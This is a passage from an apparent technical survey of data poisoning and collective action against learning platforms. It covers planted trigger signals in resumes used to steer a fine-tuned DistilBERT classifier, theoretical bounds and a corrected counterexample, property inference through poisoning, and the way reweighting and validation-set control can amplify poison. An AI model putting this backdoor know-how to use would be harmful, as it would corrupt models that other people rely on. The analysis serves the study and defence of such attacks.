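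The group must also know which label is most probable after the removal. Members can estimate this by pooling their data, and *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* gives two conditions for the method to work. First, every simplified input must occur often enough in the clean data and have a clear most probable label. This rules out setting a video's length to zero if no such videos exist. Second, applying g twice must have the same effect as applying it once. Pasting an opaque sticker on an image meets this condition, but blending a faint pattern into the pixels does not.

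### Firms that minimise a loss

Hardt and colleagues also consider a firm that picks the model with the lowest average loss from a fixed family, using a convex loss. The group then tries to make the firm choose particular parameters. At those parameters, the average gradient of the loss on the clean data would move the model away, so the members choose examples whose average gradient points in exactly the opposite direction. If their average gradient is nine times as large as that of the clean data, 10% of the data is enough to keep the model at those parameters. This result does not require an optimal classifier, but it guarantees only where the parameters end up, and the experiments on resumes do not test it.

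### The resume experiments

Hardt and colleagues used 29,783 resumes from a freelancing platform, 25,000 of them for training. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to predict which of ten software and IT skills each person had, and one person could have several. After five epochs (passes through the training data), about 97% of the model's individual skill predictions were correct. The researchers varied the number of altered resumes and the target skill across more than 2,000 training runs.

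The signal was a small dash, inserted every 20 words, that appeared nowhere in the original resumes. To measure success, they added the dash to every test resume and recorded how often the model included the target skill in its predictions and how often it ranked that skill first.

When members changed both text and labels, the strategy worked consistently with well under 0.5% of the training data (fewer than 125 resumes). Changing only the text took more resumes. The model reliably included the target skill among its predictions once about 10% of the resumes with that skill contained the dash, or about 1% of all resumes for database administrators, 2% for web developers and 5% for software developers. Even then, the strategy did not reliably make the target skill the model's top prediction.

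Hardt and colleagues suspected that the top prediction was hard to control because p was too small. To test this, they gave random labels to some of the training resumes, so that any kind of resume could have the target label. Even a small fraction of random labels greatly increased the success of the text-only strategy. Training for fewer epochs reduced the success of both strategies. Success was similar whether the dash appeared every 10 words or every 50.

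### Which predictions the experiments test

Hardt and colleagues describe a "striking correspondence" between theory and experiment. The experimental effects do go in the predicted directions. A unique pattern lets a tiny group control the classifier, and weaker competition from other labels and longer training both help the group.

The dash never occurred in the clean resumes, so ξ was zero, and the theorem for changed text and labels guarantees complete success for any positive α. In the experiments, however, success rose along an S-shaped curve as the number of altered resumes grew. The formula cannot explain where that curve rises, because the real model had to generalise from at most a few hundred altered resumes.

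The evidence on rarity is indirect. Changing the spacing had no effect, as the theorem predicts, because the dash remains equally unique, but Hardt and colleagues never varied ξ itself. Karan and colleagues came closer to doing so when they repeated the task with two groups at once. Some of their groups used characters that appeared fewer than 30 times in the original data, and with enough members these groups also succeeded almost completely.

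The random labels test the role of competing labels more directly, but they have two effects at once. They let any kind of resume have the target label, so altered examples cover more of the signal set. They also weaken every other clue in the text, which might lead the network to rely more on the dash. Either effect would help the group. Each resume also has several labels. In the text-only version, an altered resume keeps its other skills, so the dash becomes associated with them too, and the single-label theorem does not cover this case.

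Training length is only a rough proxy for ε, which nobody measured. Longer training may bring the model closer to optimal, but it also trains the model on each altered resume more times. Also, when ξ is zero, the bound stays at 1 for every ε below one half. When a briefly trained model misses the signal on most resumes, it is not near-optimal on those inputs in the theorem's sense, even if its overall accuracy is high.

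Ben-Dov and colleagues object that real classifiers depend on the training algorithm. The experiments also cannot test this, because all the reported runs used the same network architecture and the same optimiser with its default settings.

### Careless members and rival groups

Two follow-up studies with the same DistilBERT model show where analysis based on the optimal classifier is misleading. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when some members follow the instructions badly. In one test, careless members inserted the wrong character and gave their resumes a random label. With 0.5% of the population taking part, enough of these mistakes reduced the success rate from nearly 100% to below 60%.

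Mistakes by careless members hurt the group more than they would with an optimal classifier, which would treat a resume with the wrong character as a different input, so that the group would lose only those members' contributions. A group of 0.25% with a 10% error rate did better than a group of 0.5% with a 40% error rate, although the smaller group had fewer members who made no mistake (0.225% of the population against 0.3%). The network apparently generalised from one inserted character to another, so the random labels weakened the real signal. The damage was much smaller when careless members used the wrong character but the right label.

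The study of two groups found a similar problem. Each group inserted its own character and aimed for a different skill. When both characters were rare but present in the original data, the groups barely interfered with each other and sometimes helped each other. When neither character appeared in that data, success could fall from nearly 100% to about 25%. The tokenizer, which converts text into units for the model, treated the two unseen characters as identical, so both groups had unknowingly planted the same signal with conflicting labels. The signal set therefore has to be defined by what reaches the model, and a group that cannot inspect the tokenizer may misjudge how unusual its pattern is.

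If two groups plant the same signal, the optimal classifier predicts the larger group's target label. In this experiment, one group needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed, so the network did not simply predict the larger group's label.

Battiloro and colleagues give the corresponding theory for any number of groups. Groups that plant the same label on the same inputs count as one large group. When groups use separate inputs, each group's success depends on its own size. Groups of equal size that plant different labels on the same inputs all lose their guarantees.

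They also tested their bounds on other kinds of model, with two groups that together made up 30% of the data. The bounds allow for finite samples and assume that the classifier is optimal for the training set it receives. Gradient-boosted trees met the bound in all 60 configurations, half with synthetic data and half with US census data. In 17 of these the bound was too weak to rule anything out, so only the other 43 tested it. Logistic regression failed to meet the bound in two of the synthetic configurations. In both, the two groups' aims partly conflicted, and the correct labels followed a pattern that a linear model cannot represent.

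## Small prediction error versus near-optimality

The guarantees for planted signals assume a classifier that is close to optimal on inputs that carry the signal. Engineers usually know a classifier's average error instead, which can be tiny even when the classifier makes no use of the signal. How much they can infer from the average error about performance on inputs that carry the signal depends on how error is defined and how common those inputs are.

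### What the error is measured against

An error rate compares predictions with a set of correct answers. With poisoned data there are three candidates:

- the clean ground truth, here the most probable label of each input before the poisoning
- the optimal labels of the poisoned mixture
- the observed labels, which are the ones on the actual examples, mistakes included.

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 10,000 emails. A spammer wrote 50 of them (α = 0.5%), put an odd word in each that no other email contains, and got them into the data labeled "not spam". A careless annotator mislabeled a random 5% of the other 9,950. The table compares three possible filters on these 10,000 emails.

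| Filter | Wrong on clean emails, against the ground truth | Different from the mixture's optimal label | Wrong against the observed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the odd word, otherwise perfect | 0% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Optimal for the mixture | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Memorises every training label | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% |

The filter that ignores the odd word and the filter that is optimal for the mixture are both perfect on clean email, but only the optimal one lets through new spam containing the word. Emails containing the word have probability zero under the clean distribution, so clean test data contains no email on which the two filters differ. Zero error on clean inputs therefore neither implies a backdoor nor rules one out. A filter that is optimal for the mixture must have the backdoor, because every email in the mixture that contains the word is labeled "not spam".

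The memorising filter matches every observed label, but we can't infer from this how it will classify a new email containing the odd word.

A company that tests on held-out email from the same poisoned source measures its filter against the observed labels. In a test set of 1,000 emails, the filters with and without the backdoor would differ on about five.

### From average error to triggered inputs

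Let "error" mean disagreement with the mixture's optimal labels. Since the mixture consists of a share α of poisoned examples and a share 1−α of clean ones,

error on the mixture = α × error on poisoned examples + (1−α) × error on clean examples.

The clean term can't be negative, so

error on poisoned examples ≤ (error on the mixture) / α.

When α is small, low error on the mixture guarantees low error on clean inputs but not on triggered ones. With a 1% error on the mixture and α = 5%, the classifier may be wrong on up to 20% of triggered inputs. If α is 1% or less, it may be wrong on all of them. The bound for clean inputs divides by 1−α instead of α, so at α = 5% the error on clean inputs is at most about 1.05%.

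The worst case in this inequality is realistic. It occurs when a classifier makes all its mistakes on triggered inputs, as a model does when it has learned everything except a rare pattern.

Theoretical results usually bound excess risk, not how often the learned classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal one. A disagreement at an input adds to the excess risk in proportion to the difference in probability between the optimal label and the predicted one. If 60% of the examples at an input have the optimal label and 40% have the predicted one, the disagreement adds 20% of that input's probability. The same excess risk therefore allows more disagreements at inputs where clean and poisoned examples have different labels and are nearly equally common.

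For a planted signal, the lead at an input x that the classifier gets wrong is at least αP*(x) − (1−α)P₀(x)Δₓ, from the flipping condition. Adding this up over all such inputs shows that a classifier with excess risk e satisfies

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1−α)/α) · Δξ − e/α.

This is the bound for an exactly optimal classifier minus e/α. In the earlier example with α = 1%, ξ = 0.1% and Δ = 1, an excess risk e of 0.1% lowers the guarantee from 0.90 to 0.80, and an excess risk of 1% eliminates it.

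The finite-sample upper bound of Wang and colleagues has a similar structure. It limits the average loss, where loss measures the distance between the model's label probabilities and the ideal ones. If the loss is Lipschitz, a change in the ideal probabilities changes the loss by at most a constant C times as much. The average loss on triggered inputs is then at most the average loss on the mixture divided by α, plus C times the average gap between the mixture's label probabilities and the label the attacker wants. That gap is large where triggered inputs resemble clean ones, so the choice of trigger matters in their analysis.

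Testing triggered inputs directly takes far fewer examples than relying on the average error over the mixture. To guarantee 90% success at α = 0.1% from the average alone, one must show that this error is below 0.01%. Even if the classifier makes no mistakes in the test, that takes about 30,000 examples for 95% confidence. Only about 30 of those carry the trigger. A separate test on 29 triggered inputs without a failure supports the same conclusion, but only someone who knows the trigger can run it.

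### Two readings of near-optimality

Hardt and colleagues now define near-optimality input by input, while Ben-Dov and colleagues define it over the whole distribution. The two definitions are easiest to compare when there are only two labels.

Suppose the optimal label at some input has probability q and the classifier predicts the other label. Making that prediction optimal requires moving q − 1/2 of probability from the optimal label to the predicted one. Under the input-by-input reading, ε is the largest such amount at any input. Under the whole-distribution reading, ε is the average amount, weighted by how common each input is, with zero for every input where the classifier already predicts the optimal label.

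The excess risk at the same input is q − (1−q), exactly twice the amount of probability that has to move. With two labels, the whole-distribution ε is therefore half the excess risk. Near-optimality in this sense amounts to small average error, and it constrains the classifier's behavior on rare inputs just as little.

The two readings of ε give very different values for the filter that ignores the odd word. At each triggered email, all the probability is on "not spam", so half of it has to move to "spam" before the filter's answer is optimal, and the input-by-input ε is 0.5. These emails make up 0.5% of the data, so the whole-distribution ε is 0.5% of 0.5, or 0.0025.

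The input-by-input reading does support the theorem on planted signals, but it can require assuming that the group succeeds. Hardt and colleagues note that every classifier is 0.5-suboptimal, so only values of ε below one half are informative. If the signal never occurs in the clean data, every example at a triggered input has the target label, and a single triggered input with a different prediction raises ε to at least one half. For such a signal, assuming that ε is below one half is the same as assuming that the group succeeds on every triggered input.

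The assumption is more useful when some clean examples share the signal, because the theorem then shows for how many inputs the group's majority is large enough.

Measuring the input-by-input ε on a trained model is rarely possible, because it requires the true label probabilities at each triggered input, and these are hard to estimate when a text such as a resume usually occurs only once. If the signal is absent from the clean data, the probabilities are known, but then checking whether ε is below one half means checking whether the model predicts the target label, which measures the attack's success directly and makes the theorem unnecessary.

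### A counterexample and a correction

The original bound on planted signals combined the whole-distribution reading with a penalty that was much too small. Ben-Dov and colleagues quote it in this form:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1−α)/α) · Δξ − ε/(1−ε).

If ε = 0.01, α = 0.005 and ξ = 0, the middle term is zero and the bound guarantees a success rate of about 0.99.

Suppose 500 of 100,000 resumes contain a dash that no other resume has, all 500 have the target label, and the target label is never the most probable one for an ordinary resume. A classifier that ignores the dash and is otherwise optimal would be optimal everywhere if the 500 altered resumes had the labels it gives them. Relabeling them changes 0.5% of the distribution, which is within the permitted 1%, so the classifier is ε-suboptimal in the whole-distribution sense even though the attack's success rate against it is zero.

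Using the smallest possible ε makes matters worse. It is at most 0.005 here, and the old bound then guarantees at least 0.995.

The mistake is that the penalty is not divided by the poisoned share. A valid bound follows from the one for excess risk. Changing a distribution by ε in total variation changes any classifier's error rate by at most ε. Comparing the given classifier with the optimal one therefore costs at most ε for each of them, and the excess risk is at most 2ε. This gives

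S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1−α)/α) · Δξ − 2ε/α.

In the counterexample, 2ε/α is 4, so there is no guarantee. If the signal is absent from the clean data, a 90% guarantee requires α to be at least 20ε, which is 20% of the data when ε is 0.01. The conclusion that a very small group can steer an imperfect classifier therefore depends on the input-by-input reading.

Hardt and colleagues published the input-by-input version of the theorem in August 2024 and thanked Etienne Gauthier for pointing out the mistake. Gauthier, Francis Bach and Michael Jordan later described the episode in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*. They call the revised definition "conditional" suboptimality, and they compare their bounds with the original ones only for ε = 0, where the original proof is sound.

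Ben-Dov and colleagues published before the correction, and their bound for training methods that reweight the data also subtracts the old penalty, ε/(1−ε). The counterexample applies when ε is positive, but it does not affect their experiments, which measure success on trained models.

### An attack that tolerates average error

Some attacks work on any learner with a sufficiently small average error. In *Property Inference from Poisoning*, Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021) studied an attacker who wants to learn about other people's training data. For example, if several companies pool their email to train a spam filter, one might want to know how much of the others' email is negative in tone. The attacker must decide whether the share of clean examples with some property is t₀ or a larger value t₁. It contributes poisoned examples and then queries the trained model, seeing only the predicted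 labels.

All the poisoned examples have the property and the label 1. They follow the same distribution as the clean examples with the property, so at every such input the ratio of poisoned to clean examples is α to (1−α)t, where t is the true share. The optimal label therefore flips from 0 to 1 wherever the clean lead of label 0 is smaller than

α / ((1−α)t).

The rarer the property, the larger the lead that the poison can overcome. With α = 10%, the threshold is 0.37 if 30% of the clean examples have the property and 0.16 if 70% do. An input with a lead of 0.25 therefore gets label 1 in the first case and label 0 in the second. If the model is exactly optimal, the attacker can tell which case holds from a single query.

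For real learners, Chase and colleagues define an (ε,δ)-Bayes-optimal algorithm as one that, given n examples, produces a model whose excess risk is at most ε(n) with probability at least 1−δ(n). This must hold for every mixture of poisoned examples, clean examples with the property and clean examples without it. Since the definition limits only the average error, the model may answer any particular query wrongly. The attacker therefore queries many informative inputs and takes the majority answer.

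To make wrong answers costly, the attacker uses only inputs whose lead is some distance from both thresholds. For a safety margin τ, the lead must be between

(α + 2τt₁) / ((1−α)t₁) and (α − 2τt₀) / ((1−α)t₀).

The theorem states that if such inputs have a total clean probability above 2ε/τ, the attacker identifies the right share with probability at least 1−2δ. The proof again divides by a share. A wrong answer at one of these inputs adds at least 2τ times the input's clean probability to the excess risk. If the excess risk is at most ε, the inputs with wrong answers have a total clean probability of at most ε/(2τ). This is less than a quarter of the total for the informative inputs, so most of the answers are correct.

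The condition is hard to meet. In the example with 30% and 70%, a margin of τ = 0.02 means that only inputs with a lead between about 0.20 and 0.33 qualify. If the excess risk is 0.1%, more than 10% of all clean inputs must have the property and a lead in that range. If the excess risk is 1%, the theorem can't be used in this example. No lead qualifies unless the margin is below 0.048, and even just below that value, more than 42% of all inputs would need a lead within a very narrow range.

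Chase and colleagues tested the attack on logistic regression and fully connected neural networks, trained either to predict high income from census records or to detect spam in the Enron emails. The attacker tried to infer the prevalence of a particular gender or race, of negative sentiment, or of a random feature that the researchers had added to the data. In all these experiments the attacker was right more than 90% of the time with about 10% of the data poisoned. For the random feature, an earlier attack that uses the model's weights without poisoning the data was right barely more than half the time.

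The attack in these tests was more elaborate than the one in the theorem. The researchers could not compute the leads exactly, so they trained an ensemble of models and estimated the leads from the split in its votes. They queried inputs with an estimated lead between −0.4 and 0.4, a wider range than the theorem suggests. They also trained "shadow" models on data with known shares of the property to fit a linear rule for interpreting the target model's answers. The results show that trained models leak this information, but not that their excess risk was small enough for the theorem to apply.

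Nobody can measure that excess risk exactly on real email, because the optimal classifier's error rate is unknown. The excess risk is at most the model's own error rate on the mixture, and at least the difference between that rate and the error rate of any better model. For a filter with a 2% error rate, the upper limit is far too high to establish that the condition holds. Repeated training runs can help estimate δ, but only for a chosen ε.

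### Bounds that a group can compute

A group planning to plant a signal also faces unknown quantities, such as ξ and the label gap. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* replaces these population quantities with counts from the members' own data. If n of the N training examples belong to the group, its guaranteed success is roughly the share of its altered examples that lie at inputs where

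(n/N) · A − ((N−n)/N) · B > ε/(1−ε).

Here A is the share of the altered examples at that input, reduced by an allowance for chance. B is the strongest competing label's lead in everyone else's data, which the members estimate from their own data before altering it and then increase by similar allowances. The allowances shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so a group with a given share of the data gets a stronger guarantee on a larger platform. The group can compute every term except ε before it acts, and it has to assume a value for ε.

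The experiments used a million synthetic car records for training and set ε to zero. The group wanted diesel SUVs with certain features to be rated "Poor". Its signal fixed 17 of the 18 features and left only the country of manufacture free, so the signal set contained five inputs. About 7% of the original records were already in this set, and most of those were rated "Excellent".

The computed bound required the group to make up about 10% of the data for a significant effect, but just under 5% was enough in the experiment. The published counts make that plausible. If the group's cars are distributed over the five countries like the existing cars in the signal set, the number of poisoned cars exceeds the lead of "Excellent" over "Poor" in every country once α reaches about 3.9%. The averaged bound of Hardt and colleagues would require 29% to guarantee 90% success.

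Some of the remaining gap comes from statistical caution. When the group's target was "Excellent", already the most common rating at all five inputs, the true success rate was 100% for a group of any size, but the bound still gave small groups no guarantee of success.

Assuming ε = 0 is reasonable when there are only five inputs with thousands of examples each, but unrealistic when there are many possible inputs. The 18 features allow about 2.4 billion different cars, and the method for erasing a signal needs reliable estimates across all of them. With the same signal and data, the method would need a group of more than six million members, but the platform has one million users.

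### Measuring the shortfall on the training set

Battiloro and colleagues extend these bounds to several groups and define near-optimality more precisely. A classifier is ε-contamination-suboptimal if it would be optimal after one replaced a share ε of the training distribution with other examples:

Q = (1−ε)P̂ + εR.

P̂ is the distribution of the actual training set, and R can be any distribution. The definition avoids a slip in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, which requires a lead of ε/(1−ε) under total variation where it should require 2ε.

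Since P̂ is a finite data set, a platform can compute the smallest ε that its classifier satisfies. At each distinct input in the signal set, it counts the examples with the most common label and subtracts the number with the label that the classifier predicts. The sum of these differences, divided by N, must be at most ε/(1−ε). This works because adding examples with the predicted label, until there are as many as with the most common label, makes a prediction optimal with the fewest additions. A group can't do the calculation alone, because it lacks the other users' data.

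The calculation also shows that the guarantee is weaker than it has to be. The definition limits the total shortfall over all inputs, but the bound requires a lead of ε/(1−ε) at each input. Suppose a group with 5% of the data spreads its examples evenly over five inputs that nobody else uses, so that it leads by 1% of the data at each. With ε = 0.01, the required lead is 1.01%, and the guarantee falls from complete success to nothing, even before any allowance for chance. Yet a classifier with a total shortfall of 1.01% can get at most one of the five inputs wrong, so the group's success is at least 80%.

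Battiloro and colleagues set ε to zero in their tests with two groups instead of measuring it. This makes the bound as high as possible and therefore the easiest to violate. One of their data sets contained 877,909 US census records from the 12 most populous states, and the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The groups fixed most of the ten features and chose target labels.

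When both groups planted the same label, the bound guaranteed each about 99% success, and each achieved 100% with both the boosted trees and the logistic regression. When they planted opposite labels on the same inputs, the larger group succeeded completely, while groups of equal size got 52% and 48%. The bound was looser when the groups' aims conflicted only on some inputs. With an even split, the second group was guaranteed 31% success and achieved 46%.

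In one of the two synthetic cases where logistic regression violated the bound, the second group made up 15% of the data and had a guaranteed success rate of 78%. Its actual success rate was 79% with boosted trees but only 69% with logistic regression. If the trees' predictions are optimal at those inputs, about 9% of the group's altered examples, or about 1.4% of the training set, were ones that logistic regression missed and an optimal classifier would have got right. The same calculation gives about 1.9% of the training set for the other violation. Shortfalls this small are easy to overlook in an overall accuracy figure, but they were enough to violate the bound. Removing the regularisation, which penalises large weights, did not change the success rates.

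The definition covers only inputs that occur in the training set, and the bounds assume a finite number of possible inputs. These conditions suit census records with a few categories per feature. But almost every resume or email is unique, and the ones that matter are new texts to which someone later adds the signal. For such data, the platform's calculation would show only whether the classifier reproduces the labels of the altered training examples, as the memorising spam filter does.

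## Training methods that reweight the data

The bounds for planted signals give every training example equal weight, but some training methods do not. Ben-Dov and colleagues argue that no one can predict a group's success without knowing the training algorithm. They support this with gradient descent and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which reweights the training data.

DRO is a family of methods that train a model to do well on the part of the data where it performs worst, instead of on average. Companies use it because a model with high average accuracy can fail badly on a small group. A standard test is Waterbirds, a set of photos in which researchers pasted birds onto backgrounds so that 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. A model trained by ordinary ERM relies on the background. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports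 that its accuracy is 97% on average but only 73% on waterbirds over land.

### Effective size

Ben-Dov and colleagues replace the poisoned share α with an effective size:

αeff = (total weight of the group's examples) / (total weight of all examples).

They then put αeff into the bound for optimal classifiers and add a correction term, which matters because the weights also change the clean data. Suppose a training method counts every email containing the word "invoice" 20 times, whatever its label. A group that planted this word gains a much larger effective size, but the majority label among those emails stays the same, and so does the optimal label. Weights can change an optimal label only if they differ between examples with the same input and different labels, as they do in methods that weight examples by the model's mistakes.

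### Just train twice

Liu and colleagues' method, JTT, trains two models in sequence on the same data. It trains the first only briefly or with strong regularisation, so that the model learns little beyond the easy patterns. It then trains the second with every example that the first model misclassified repeated λ times. Liu and colleagues used λ = 100 for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA (a dataset of celebrity portraits), and 6 for two text datasets. On Waterbirds, JTT raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 73% to 87% and lowered average accuracy by four points.

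Let e be the first model's error rate on all the training data and q its error rate on the group's examples. The average weight of a training example in the second stage is λe + (1−e), and the average weight of a group member's example is λq + (1−q). Since the group supplies a share α of the examples,

αeff = α(λq + 1 − q) / (λe + 1 − e).

The effective size exceeds α exactly when q exceeds e, that is, when the first model does worse on the group's examples than on the full dataset. The table shows three cases with λ = 20.

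| Share α | Error on the group's examples (q) | Error on all examples (e) | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 16% | 45% |
| 30% | 2% | 8% | 16% |

A group of 2% that the first model hasn't learned to recognise gets six times the weight its size would give it. A group of 30% that the first model already gets right loses almost half its weight and ends up with much less than the group of 10%. Recruiting more members can therefore backfire if the first model learns the signal because of them.

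The earlier example of the word "invoice", with 10 clean emails marked "not spam", shows the reversal. Suppose both stages of training follow the majority. If a poisoner adds 5 emails marked "spam", the first stage predicts "not spam" and gets those 5 wrong. The second stage counts each mistake 20 times, so the 5 emails count as 100 against 10, and the label flips to "spam". If the poisoner adds 20 emails, the first stage predicts "spam" and gets the 10 clean emails wrong. These then count as 200 against 20, and the label returns to "not spam". Both results would be the opposite without reweighting. A poisoner who adds enough emails to win the first-stage majority needs more than 200 to make the final label "spam".

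### Small groups gain and large groups lose

Ben-Dov and colleagues compared ERM, JTT and a related method called Learning from Failure (LfF). LfF trains two networks side by side. The first uses a loss that favours examples it already fits, so it specialises in easy patterns. The second gives each example the weight

(first network's loss) / (first network's loss + second network's loss).

If the first network has a loss of 2 on an example and the second has a loss of 0.5, the example gets a weight of 0.8. If the first network's loss is 0.1 instead, the weight is about 0.17.

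One experiment used points spread evenly over a square, labelled by whether they lay in the left or right half. The group moved its points into the bottom half and gave them all one label, hoping the model would give this label to every point there. The other experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs. The group changed every second pixel in every second row by 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, a practically invisible change.

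In both experiments, small groups had more success against JTT and LfF than against ERM, and large groups had less. The advantage disappeared when the group's share reached about 20% for the points and about 10% for the photographs. The bound for an optimal classifier always rises with α and gives no reason to expect that a large group would do better against ERM. Ben-Dov and colleagues advise groups facing such methods to stay small.

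Their explanation is that the first model's error on the group falls as the group grows, as in the table. They don't report q or e for these runs, so the experiments support the direction of the formula but not its numbers. For the points, an optimal first stage would learn the signal only once the group's share reached one third, where its examples start to outnumber the clean ones with the other label. If the explanation is right, the actual network learned much of the signal at shares well below one third.

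The results on photographs are harder to explain with the optimal classifier. Almost no unaltered photo has the pattern, so an optimal classifier for the reweighted data would give the group complete success at any effective size above zero. Large groups' loss of success on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from how the network generalises, which αeff doesn't describe.

### A separate test of JTT

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested whether JTT can tell minority-group images from poisoned ones. They added a white square to some Waterbirds images, labelled them as waterbirds and made them 1% of the training set. JTT's first stage misclassified 98.5% of the poisoned images, 94.6% of the images of waterbirds over land, which JTT is supposed to help, and 5% of the images in the large groups.

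These rates and the group sizes give an overall first-stage error of about 8.2%. At λ = 100, the formula then gives an effective size of about 11% for the poison, up from 1%. The backdoor worked on 20% of the test images, but on only 0.5% when the researchers removed the poisoned images from the list of mistakes by hand. On CelebA, the figures were 98% and 0.3%.

That comparison makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is. After the removal, the poisoned Waterbirds images count once while the other mistakes count 100 times, so the poison's effective size is about 0.12%, well below its share under ordinary training. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also made the fairer comparison with ERM, using a different attack on CelebA that lowers accuracy on a chosen group. With 1% of the data poisoned, that group's accuracy fell by 14% under JTT and by 0.1% under ERM. With 2% poisoned, it fell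 by 47% under JTT and by 0.3% under ERM. These poisoned shares are too small to test whether large groups lose.

In the same experiments, effective size sometimes failed to predict the attack's success. Raising λ from 20 to 50 and then to 100 increased the effective size of the Waterbirds poison from about 8% to 10% and then 11%, but the attack's success rate fell from 67% to 29% and then 20%. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues call this surprising and offer no explanation. Average accuracy also fell, from 91.5% to 86.7%, so the heavier weights affected more than the model's response to the poison.

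A better list of mistakes might seem to be the remedy, but Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues give a reason why the first model's loss cannot provide one. Take two labels, and let the poisoner copy examples from the group that the first model classifies most confidently, then flip their labels. If the model gives the correct label an average probability of 95% on that group, it gives the flipped label 5%. No legitimate group can average below 5% as long as the model is less confident in every kind of flipped example than it is in its best group. The poison therefore looks harder to learn than any real minority, and a rule that boosts hard examples will boost the poison as well. (Their full theorem also needs the losses within each group not to vary too much.)

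### CVaR-DRO and changing weights

Unlike JTT, which fixes its weights once, CVaR-DRO recalculates them at every step. It minimises the average loss over the fraction k of examples with the highest losses, an objective named after conditional value at risk, a measure of financial risk. In practice, it computes the loss of each example in a small batch, ignores the examples with the lowest losses and updates the model on the rest. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved that their algorithms for this objective are efficient when the loss is convex, but the loss of a neural network is not convex.

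Each example in the worst fraction k has a weight of 1/k, and every other example has a weight of zero. The effective size of a group with a fraction α of the data can therefore range from zero to α/k, capped at 1. With k = 0.2, a group with 10% of the data makes up half of the effective data while the model gets the group's examples wrong. Once the model has learned them, their weight falls to zero. The model may then forget the signal, and the cycle starts again.

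Ben-Dov and colleagues observed such cycles on Waterbirds with a group of 30%, whose success rate swung between nearly 0% and nearly 100% from one epoch to the next. This behaviour can also occur without poison. On clean Waterbirds data, Liu and colleagues found that waterbirds over land varied between 1% and 10% of the examples that CVaR-DRO concentrated on.

Ben-Dov and colleagues also give a formula for DRO methods that guard against every distribution within some distance R of the training data. Among those distributions is one in which the group's share is

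α + (1−α)R/D,

where D is the distance between the group's examples and the whole mixture. The published formula leaves out the factor 1−α, which makes it too generous. If the distance is total variation, R is 0.2 and no clean example carries the signal, then D is 0.7 for a group of 30%. The group's share can rise to 50%, the most that moving 20% of the probability allows, whereas the published version gives 59%. The formula shows that a favourable distribution exists within the set, but not that training will settle on it.

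### Control of the validation set

When a model changes this much between epochs, the choice of when to stop decides which model the company deploys. Companies usually keep the version with the highest accuracy on a validation set, data held back from training. Suppose the group controls a share β of that set. Every example it plants there has the target label, so

validation accuracy = β × success + (1−β) × clean accuracy.

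Suppose one version of the model has learned the signal perfectly and is 85% accurate on clean data, while another doesn't use the signal and is 95% accurate on clean data. The first scores higher if β is more than about 9%. The group's share of the training data doesn't affect this comparison, only whether training ever produces a version that has learned the signal.

Ben-Dov and colleagues prove a related result for an idealised version of CVaR-DRO. It produces a series of classifiers, each Bayes-optimal for the distribution on which the previous one did worst, and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy. (Their critique thus still relies on optimal classifiers, only not on the one for the training mixture.) If β is larger than α, the group's success exceeds its success against the ordinary optimal classifier by at least

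(1−α) × (gain in validation accuracy) / (β−α).

The published version again lacks the factor 1−α. It can't hold when β is 1, because validation accuracy is then the same as success and the two gains must be equal. If the data is split at random, β is about equal to α and the result gives no guarantee.

The validation set also mattered in the experiments. On Waterbirds, the researchers first used a validation set with no planted examples and stopped CVaR-DRO at the highest validation accuracy. The group had no success at any size they tried. Accuracy on a clean validation set doesn't measure whether the model has learned the signal. It probably falls in the epochs when the model concentrates on the group's examples and neglects the others, so the researchers' stopping rule would not select those epochs.

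They then planted the signal in both the training and validation sets, on Waterbirds and CIFAR-10, with the group controlling either 0.1% or 10% of the training data. Under CVaR-DRO, success depended far more on the group's share of the validation data than on its share of the training data. Under ERM, the training share mattered far more. On CIFAR-10 with ERM, a group with 10% of the training data had a success rate near 100% regardless of the validation set, while a group with 0.1% never exceeded 40%, even when it controlled all the validation data.

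Validation sets can be so small that an attacker needs to alter only a few examples. JTT also depends on a validation set for choosing its settings, and Liu and colleagues found that it still worked well on Waterbirds with only 119 validation examples. Altering a dozen of them would change a tenth of the set. But a company that collects a small validation set separately and checks it by hand can keep planted examples out more easily than it can clean its training data. In these experiments, keeping them out of the validation set was enough to stop the attack on CVaR-DRO.

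### Differential privacy

Some training methods limit how much weight any one example can have. Differential privacy does this to protect the people who supplied the data. A training algorithm is differentially private if changing one record alters the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of eᵇ, plus a tiny additive term. A smaller privacy budget b (usually written ε) means stronger protection.

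The usual method, DP-SGD, modifies gradient descent by clipping each example's gradient, which is that example's contribution to the model update, to a maximum length C. It then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. Clipping reweights the data in the opposite direction to JTT. An example whose gradient is four times the limit gets a quarter of its original weight. If this happens to every example in a group that makes up 2% of the data, and no other gradient exceeds the limit, the group's effective share is about 0.5%.

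Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, analysed a group that wants to steer a model to particular parameters, as in Hardt and colleagues' result on gradients. After T training steps, the distance between the model's parameters and the group's target is, with high probability, at most

(1−ηB)ᵀ × (starting distance) + (σC/m) × [1 − (1−ηB)ᵀ]/B × (√d + a constant).

Here η is the learning rate, σ the noise level, m the smallest batch size and d the number of parameters. B measures how strongly the group pulls on the model and grows with the group's size. The first term shrinks to zero as training continues, but the second approaches a fixed value because the noise keeps pushing the model away. A larger group reduces both terms. A higher clipping limit strengthens the pull but also increases the noise.

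This theorem assumes that the group can tailor its examples to the current model at every step. Solanki and colleagues used fixed signals in their experiments and measured success by the model's predictions, so the results don't test the bound. They trained on the resumes with the planted dash, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and records from a bank's marketing campaign, with budgets from 1 to 15. On all four datasets, a group needed a larger share for near-complete success as the budget tightened.

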